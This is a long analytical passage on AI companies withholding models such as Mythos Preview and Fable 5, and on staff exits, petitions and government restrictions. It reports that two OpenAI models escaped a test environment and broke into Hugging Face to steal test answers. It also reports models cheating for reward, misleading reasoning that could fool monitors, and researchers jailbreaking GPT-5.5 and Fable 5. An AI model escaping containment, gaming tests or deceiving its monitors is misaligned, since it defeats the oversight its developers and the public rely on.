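Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety framework did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Its trustees reportedly had a role in limiting the rollout, but Anthropic could have reversed the decision without breaking its own policy.

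Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it hoped to release models of that class once it had new safeguards. This condition was more definite than anything Google gave LaMDA's builders, but it was still loose, because Anthropic's updates on the programme in May and June did not say what test the safeguards had to pass.

Sceptics offered other explanations for the restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and said it had "elements of a publicity stunt". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* suggested that Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, but gave no figures. Cost may well have been a second reason, since Anthropic later charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models. But the evidence of danger was much stronger than for GPT-2, and some of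 it came from outside testers.

### Unauthorised use from the first day

On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. They had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment.

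The gap in the restriction had therefore lasted two weeks before the public heard of it. There is no sign that anyone obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the intruders, which Meta could not do after LLaMA's weights leaked. The group seems to have done no harm. However, the public knows about them only because somebody spoke to Bloomberg, so other people may have gained access too.

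As in most of the earlier leaks, there is no sign that an unhappy employee was responsible. Counting only the approved organisations, of which there were about 50, understates how many people could let an outsider in, because it leaves out the developer's own contractors.

### A rival after 16 days

When Anthropic announced the restriction, its researcher Logan Graham predicted that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI and others were already working on them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to users on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and to developers through its API the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

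OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days, so it must have developed its model independently. It is unclear whether Anthropic's announcement made OpenAI hurry.

The UK's AISI soon tested GPT-5.5 on two kinds of task. The first was a set of self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. On the hardest puzzles, which AISI classes as expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%.

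The second task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The network had no active defenders, so neither result proves that the models could break into a well-protected company.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. But OpenAI also limited access to its model's capabilities, putting strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and keeping less restricted versions for vetted security specialists.

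With six hours of work, AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got past those safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked. OpenAI's launch may therefore have undone part of Anthropic's restriction within weeks for skilled and determined attackers.

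### Why the first tests missed Mythos Preview's lead

Later tests showed that Mythos Preview was further ahead than AISI's first comparison suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, and an attacker needs both. Epoch combined the results of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single score and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025.

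Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five months. The ranges overlap, but Epoch judged Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits.

The first tests didn't show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 for two reasons. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training was complete, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a stronger version. Many of the tests were also too easy. If two models score close to the maximum, the results can't show how much better one of them is. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are newer and harder tests of exploit development, showed the gap.

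AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

Such small samples prove little by themselves. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times between them, chance alone would produce a split of six to three or wider about 37% of the time. Epoch's combined score is better evidence because it covers many more tasks.

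Graham's forecast also looks more accurate under Epoch's estimate. If progress had stayed on the earlier trend, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, seven months after the announcement and just inside the range Graham forecast. A rival took 16 days to launch something that looked comparable, but matching Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits was harder.

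In June, OpenAI claimed a higher score than Anthropic on a test called CyberGym. Its updated specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, got 85.6%, while Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, got 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. But Epoch considers CyberGym nearly exhausted, so a two-point gap means very little.

### Was Fable 5 ready?

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

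The launch therefore ended the restriction on the model's general abilities, such as programming and scientific research, but kept the one on hacking (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This let Anthropic sell most of what it had been withholding while still limiting access to the abilities it was worried about.

The timing of the launch is harder to explain. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such models. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, repeated that Anthropic had yet to develop these safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later.

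Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before that week. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams, doubling the number of people working on the problem. The company, government testers and private firms had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. In early June, Anthropic probably meant that its safeguards were unfinished or not fully tested, but few readers would have guessed that a launch was days away.

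Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for nearly seven weeks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. There is no direct evidence that either reason set the launch date. The decision probably counts as sustained, because Anthropic had named safeguards as its condition and kept the most dangerous ability restricted after the launch. But the company alone judged whether the condition had been met, so outsiders largely have to trust its judgment.

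### The government's order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

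Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every other model it tested could produce the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic has the most to gain from this account, but it adds that government researchers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

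On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more requests that were harmless, which CyberScoop expected would make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

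The limits that Anthropic chose and the limits that the government imposed overlapped in June:

| Dates in 2026 | Limit | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 9 June | Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| From 9 June | Fable 5 was open to all, but with hacking requests diverted to a weaker model | Anthropic |
| From 9 June | Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
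| 12 June to 1 July | Nobody could use Fable 5 | The government barred foreign nationals; Anthropic switched it off for everyone in order to comply |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers could use Mythos 5 | The same |

Anthropic faced outside pressure even over the limits it chose itself. While Mythos Preview was still restricted, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. Anthropic nevertheless announced about 150 more partners on 2 June. Amodei later resisted government requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5, so by July that restriction was partly a joint decision.

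The order applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic's models were under the controls. Axios could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently, but it mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI, so the order cost Anthropic sales while similar abilities stayed on the market.

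### Did anyone leave?

Neither Anthropic's posts about the case nor the coverage by Fortune and Axios mentions anyone leaving over the restriction. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because neither Anthropic nor the reporters set out to look for departures, and engineers may have resigned without giving a reason. Whether anyone left over the restriction is also a separate question from the doubts some staff have raised about still stronger models.

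The restriction probably caused less resentment at Anthropic than there was at Google. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview in their own work from February. The company published a 244-page report on the model's abilities, and within weeks some of the world's largest software companies were using it. Unlike LaMDA's builders, those who built Mythos Preview could also expect a similar model to be released, and those who moved to the safeguards teams could help make that happen.

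The June order barred some employees from models they had helped to build, which might have been worse for morale, but they could blame the government rather than their employer.

### What did the 63 days buy?

The clearest gains went to organisations that could repair their own software. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity, but Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed.

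Public records also support this. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in usage, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws in a search on that scale. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

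Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support his doubts. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and could judge which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers time.

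Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Outside security firms checked many of the suspected flaws before Anthropic reported them to the maintainers. Openwall (2026) recorded the company's figures for reports and repairs as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

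| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. If maintainers worked at a steady pace between the two dates, they had patched about 150 flaws by the time Fable 5 came out, or roughly a quarter of the November total. At that pace they would need nearly four more years to deal with the rest of the reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those flaws are too minor to be worth fixing, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs, so the true backlog is probably smaller.

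An outside check raised further doubts about the figures. Around five months into the project, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for a security company that sells its own data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his comparison against the ledger.

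The main obstacle was a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By contrast, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies fixing their own code.

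The 63 days therefore gave well-staffed companies a useful head start and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards, but they did little for volunteers. Holding Fable 5 back for another two months would probably have let them patch about 200 more open-source flaws. Thousands would have remained, and preventing their exploitation would still have depended on keeping Mythos-level hacking skills away from attackers, which Anthropic was trying to do with Fable 5's safeguards anyway.

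## Do AI staff leave over restraint or over release?

AI staff have left over both restraint and release. Character.AI's founders quit Google because it would not launch their chatbot, but most of the best-known resignations since then have been by researchers who complained that their company was moving too fast. Most of these researchers objected to their employer's priorities, a military contract or the whole race between developers rather than to the release of a particular model, so it is harder to say what would have kept them.

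### Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI?

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic. The usual account is that they left over safety. Fortune (2026) reports that one of their worries was that commercial pressure was diverting OpenAI from its mission of making powerful AI benefit humanity. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

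Amodei has disputed part of this account. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling AI. He had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said they disagreed about how to do it, and that arguing with someone else's vision from inside their company was unproductive. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he talked more about trust. He said almost everyone had told him that having seven co-founders would be a disaster, and had objected even more to his giving all seven equal shares, but that some of the group had known one another for a long time.

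These accounts are compatible, since people can be happy to sell a technology and still distrust those in charge of selling it. Both are convenient for Anthropic. The company presents itself as the careful alternative to OpenAI, so it benefits if people believe its founders left over safety. By 2024 it was selling a lot of AI, so it also helped to say that the founders had never objected to commerce. Money seems a weak explanation for their departure, since Amodei told Kahn in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money."

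Their departure did not slow the industry down. Rumours about their unreleased first Claude reportedly helped push OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, and OpenAI had lost some of the people most likely to argue for waiting. Staff who leave because their employer is too hasty can therefore create a new competitor, just as Character.AI's founders did after leaving Google.

### The 2024 resignations at OpenAI

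Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than humans. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed for some time with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks.

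Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, made no such complaint when he left. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build advanced AI safely. But he then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system, and that choice is better evidence of his views than his parting statement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left in April. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put shares worth about $1.7 million at risk. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that anyone had already earned by working there long enough.

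Leike complained mostly about how OpenAI divided its resources. More computing power for his team might have kept him, while postponing a launch by a few months might not have. Kokotajlo had stopped trusting the people in charge, which is much harder for a company to fix.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Anthropic has also had safety resignations. Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research who warned that the world was in peril, left in February 2026. Jacob Coxon left on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Like the engineers who left Google because it would not release LaMDA, Coxon built models, but he wanted more restraint.

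Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. But in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected it would have to cut corners later if the race continued, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. Anthropic probably could not have kept him by withholding one more model.

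Some people suspected a publicity stunt, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues convincingly against this, since no bank running a share sale would want such headlines weeks before it. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

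Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed at the company, though he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low.

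Two people can therefore have similar fears and make opposite choices. Their jobs may explain part of the difference. A safety researcher who is afraid of AI can believe that their work makes things better, while someone in pretraining works to make the models stronger. If that is right, a developer will lose its model builders before its safety staff as alarm grows, although two people are very weak evidence for this.

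### Project Maven and the Pentagon dispute of 2026

A company can also sell a model widely but refuse to allow a particular use. Such refusals affect morale too, and the clearest examples come from military work.

In 2018 Google worked with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for target selection. Some 4,000 employees protested, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026), and several resigned. Fortune (2026) reports that Google decided not to renew the contract and was wary of defence work for years afterwards.

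Eight years later, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. US defence and intelligence agencies had been able to use Claude since late 2024 through Anthropic's partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir, and some Anthropic employees had asked whether it might be used in operations that killed people (*A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026)). But Anthropic would not permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026)).

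The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic employees cheered the decision online. Outside commentators had predicted that some would resign if the company gave in, so the refusal may have prevented departures as well as raising morale. In response to the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

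The same employees might not have cheered if Anthropic had shelved Claude. The company lost a customer by refusing, but everyone who had worked on the model could still see millions of people using it.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed an open letter urging their leaders to follow Anthropic's example (Fortune (2026)). They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. The letter later had nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, also filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

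In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware, resigned from OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. She said her issue was that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined" (AFP, *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal*, 2026). Early reports described her as the head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected this, so her departure was a smaller loss to OpenAI than it first appeared.

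More than 100 Google AI staff wrote to Dean asking him to stop any deal that crossed the same lines. "We love working at Google and want to be proud of our work," they wrote (Nexstar Media, 2026). On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, sent Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to reject a classified military AI contract (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They pointed out that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on a classified network cut off from the internet. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day.

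The contract ruled out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. The next day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. He was still at Google three months later. DeepMind's British staff voted 98% in favour of joining a union. Their demands included an independent ethics body and an end to military use.

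Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over its unrestricted AI deal with the Pentagon, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how he spent months asking senior people, including well-known advocates of AI safety, to take a stand against the deal, and how nearly all of them declined.

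Google's staff had much less influence in 2026 than in 2018. Far fewer signed, and Google had more to lose. It had removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles, won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract and supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Resignation was also a weaker threat because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar contracts (Fortune (2026)). An engineer who wanted to avoid such work at a leading developer had few options besides Anthropic.

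### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such development.

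The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, under rules that would bind every company at once (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

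| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn may overstate Anthropic's size. Fortune (2026) reported that it had only "more than 2,500" employees in August. If the true number was close to that, about a fifth of employees had signed.

Amodei signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed it and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Staff at either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, so the signatures are good evidence of what they were willing to say in public but weaker evidence that they were putting pressure on the companies.

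The list is more surprising because it includes model builders such as Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder. LaMDA's builders seem unlikely to have written that in 2021.

The signatories also disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Coxon also signed, and resigned six weeks later.

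### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Scoop*, a report for Axios (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies.

The sources gave technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The newest internal models show less of this reasoning, and some write misleading reasoning, so a human monitor may approve something dangerous.

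Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future models for internal use and sell outsiders only products built with them. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first.

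An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when that was costly. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson denied that staff had these doubts.

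The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its own researchers' access. These restrictions were stricter than almost any that Google placed on LaMDA, whose builders could keep working on it.

### Why has the pressure changed direction?

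Around 2021, some AI staff already wanted more restraint while others wanted faster release. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI less than a year before Character.AI's founders left Google. By 2026, concern about speed had become much more common among the people who build the models, or at least much more public.

Stronger models are probably the main reason. In 2021 a chatbot could embarrass its developer or mislead a user. By 2026 models could break into other companies' computers, and staff had watched them take over much of their own work. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the Hugging Face breach when he signed the petition. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that progress was much faster than he had expected even a year before. Stronger models would also explain why people signed at companies with very different cultures. The breach may have mattered less than the dates suggest,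 because drafting and recruiting must have begun before the petition appeared, perhaps before OpenAI's disclosure.

Hiring explains the differences between companies better than it explains the change over time. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, including Coxon, who joined because of its reputation for safety, and Leike, who left a competitor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Such hiring could account for Anthropic's large share of the signatures. But Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If he is right to worry, recruitment should be making Anthropic's staff less cautious on average. Recruitment also can't explain why people at Meta signed.

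Share ownership should push staff towards release. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion as it prepared to go public. At that price, an employee with a hundred-thousandth of the company would have $20 million, and would lose $2 million if a delayed model cut the share price by a tenth. Concern has grown among staff despite such incentives, which makes it more credible. But wealth may still influence how they express it. Employees lose no money by signing a petition that their chief executive has also signed, but they can lose a fortune by leaving before their shares vest, which may be one reason why so many signed and so few left. Once employees can sell their shares, they will lose less by resigning, and Anthropic and OpenAI may see more departures of every kind.

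Internal use may also have made restraint easier to accept. Staff can now use an unreleased model in their own work, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and can become famous for the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. LaMDA's builders had no comparable benefit. Staff who benefit from a private model have a selfish reason to want it kept private, so outsiders should be a little suspicious of the proposal to reserve future models for internal use. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment on the petition that rules covering only public models could leave the strongest systems in the hands of a select few. But this self-interest cannot explain why other employees want training to stop, since they would lose the private models too.

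### Who is missing from the evidence?

Everyone quoted in these debates chose to speak. When Trask counted, about 90% of Anthropic's staff and 97% of OpenAI's had not signed the petition. Some of them must have disagreed with it, but others were probably busy, had never seen it or disliked petitions. Mills's two dozen sources would be less than 0.2% of the two companies' combined staff on LinkedIn, even if all of them worked there. They can show that staff are arguing, but not how many are on each side.

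Employees who think their company is too cautious are especially easy to miss, because an engineer who is tired of waiting for a launch can join a competitor or start a company and describe the move as an exciting opportunity. A researcher who resigns over the fate of humanity has a good reason to say so publicly and will find a large audience. At Anthropic, complaining about too much caution would also mean contradicting the chief executive. Employees who want more caution face risks too. The 2024 open letter about confidentiality agreements also alleged that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Fear of retaliation may explain why almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, even though their employers supported the petition.

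Some companies are barely represented among the signatories. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was absent. Its researchers may care less about pacing AI, or they may think signing would hurt their careers.

An anonymous survey would be far more informative than another petition. It would have to cover every researcher at a company, use the same questions each year, and include people who had considered leaving because a launch came too late as well as those who thought one came too soon. A company could run one cheaply, and some may already have done so without publishing the results.

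## How often does holding back lead to exits, leaks or rival launches?

Developers and journalists have documented about a dozen decisions to hold back an AI system in enough detail to compare them. Of the twelve cases below, one clearly led to departures, two involved leaks, and in four a rival launched something comparable within a year. Twelve cases are too few for reliable rates, and the way such cases become public probably makes exits look more common than they are.

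### Rules for counting

An exit counts only if the person who left, or a reliable report, links it to the decision. Working on a withheld system and later resigning is not enough.

A leak here means that outsiders obtained the weights or used the system without permission. This excludes news about a system, such as the 2022 rumours about the first Claude.

A rival launch means that another organisation made a comparable system generally available within 12 months and before the developer released its own. The 12 months start when the developer announced its system, or when it finished the system if it said nothing at the time. Cases where the public could already get a comparable system appear separately, because a decision to hold back can't have caused an earlier launch.

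### Five smaller cases

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent much of the intervening time testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody has reported an exit or a leak from those seven months, and no competitor launched an equally capable model. OpenAI kept roughly to its schedule for GPT-4 even while it was rushing out ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. That release may have made the wait easier by putting the company ahead of its rivals.

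Voice Engine, also from OpenAI, imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022. In a 2024 preview quoted by FlowingData (2024), the company said it was being cautious about a broader release because people could misuse synthetic voices. It promised only to make a "more informed decision" later about whether and how to deploy the tool widely, which gave its engineers no target to meet.

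The engineers did see part of their work reach the public. OpenAI says it launched Voice Engine only to power ChatGPT's Voice Mode, which had used the system since September 2023 with voices the company selected. OpenAI therefore withheld the ability to copy a stranger's voice while millions of people could use the rest. Anthropic later took a similar approach with Fable 5, withholding its hacking ability.

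Microsoft was stricter with VALL-E 2, a voice-copying system it described in 2024. It put samples online, some made from only three seconds of a speaker's voice, but said it had no plans to turn the system into a product or open it to the public. Microsoft reported that VALL-E 2 could produce natural speech in a speaker's exact voice, though it based this conclusion on two collections of recordings. Companies such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice copying to the public. Their products may not have been as good, but fraudsters could use them to copy voices without OpenAI's or Microsoft's systems.

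OpenAI's text watermark is an unusual case because the company was withholding a safeguard. A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from several likely ones. The watermarking tool slightly changes those choices, which leaves a pattern that a detector can find. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* cites internal documents, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, according to which the tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the watermark seems to have come close to that standard.

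By August 2024, OpenAI's watermark for ChatGPT text had been ready for about a year, but the company had not released it. In an April 2023 OpenAI survey cited by Willison (2024), people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users in another OpenAI survey said the technology would put them off, according to the Journal's text as reproduced by OODA Loop. OpenAI also worried that the tool would unfairly affect people who are not native English speakers. One of the Journal's sources said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", which sounds like impatience. Google has a similar watermark called SynthID, but watermarking Google's text doesn't help identify ChatGPT's, so a competitor's watermark could not replace OpenAI's.

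The Apple case is the hardest to classify. In early 2025 the team that built Apple's AI models wanted to release several of them as open source. Tilley and Ma report in The Information that this would have shown the team's progress and brought in help from outside researchers, but would also have revealed how much worse the models became when Apple shrank them to fit on an iPhone. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, decided against it. According to 9to5Mac's account of the same report, he emailed the team's head, Ruoming Pang, that there were already plenty of open-source models. heise online's *Apple wanted to make basic AI models open source* adds that Apple's models performed worse than those of Alibaba and Google.

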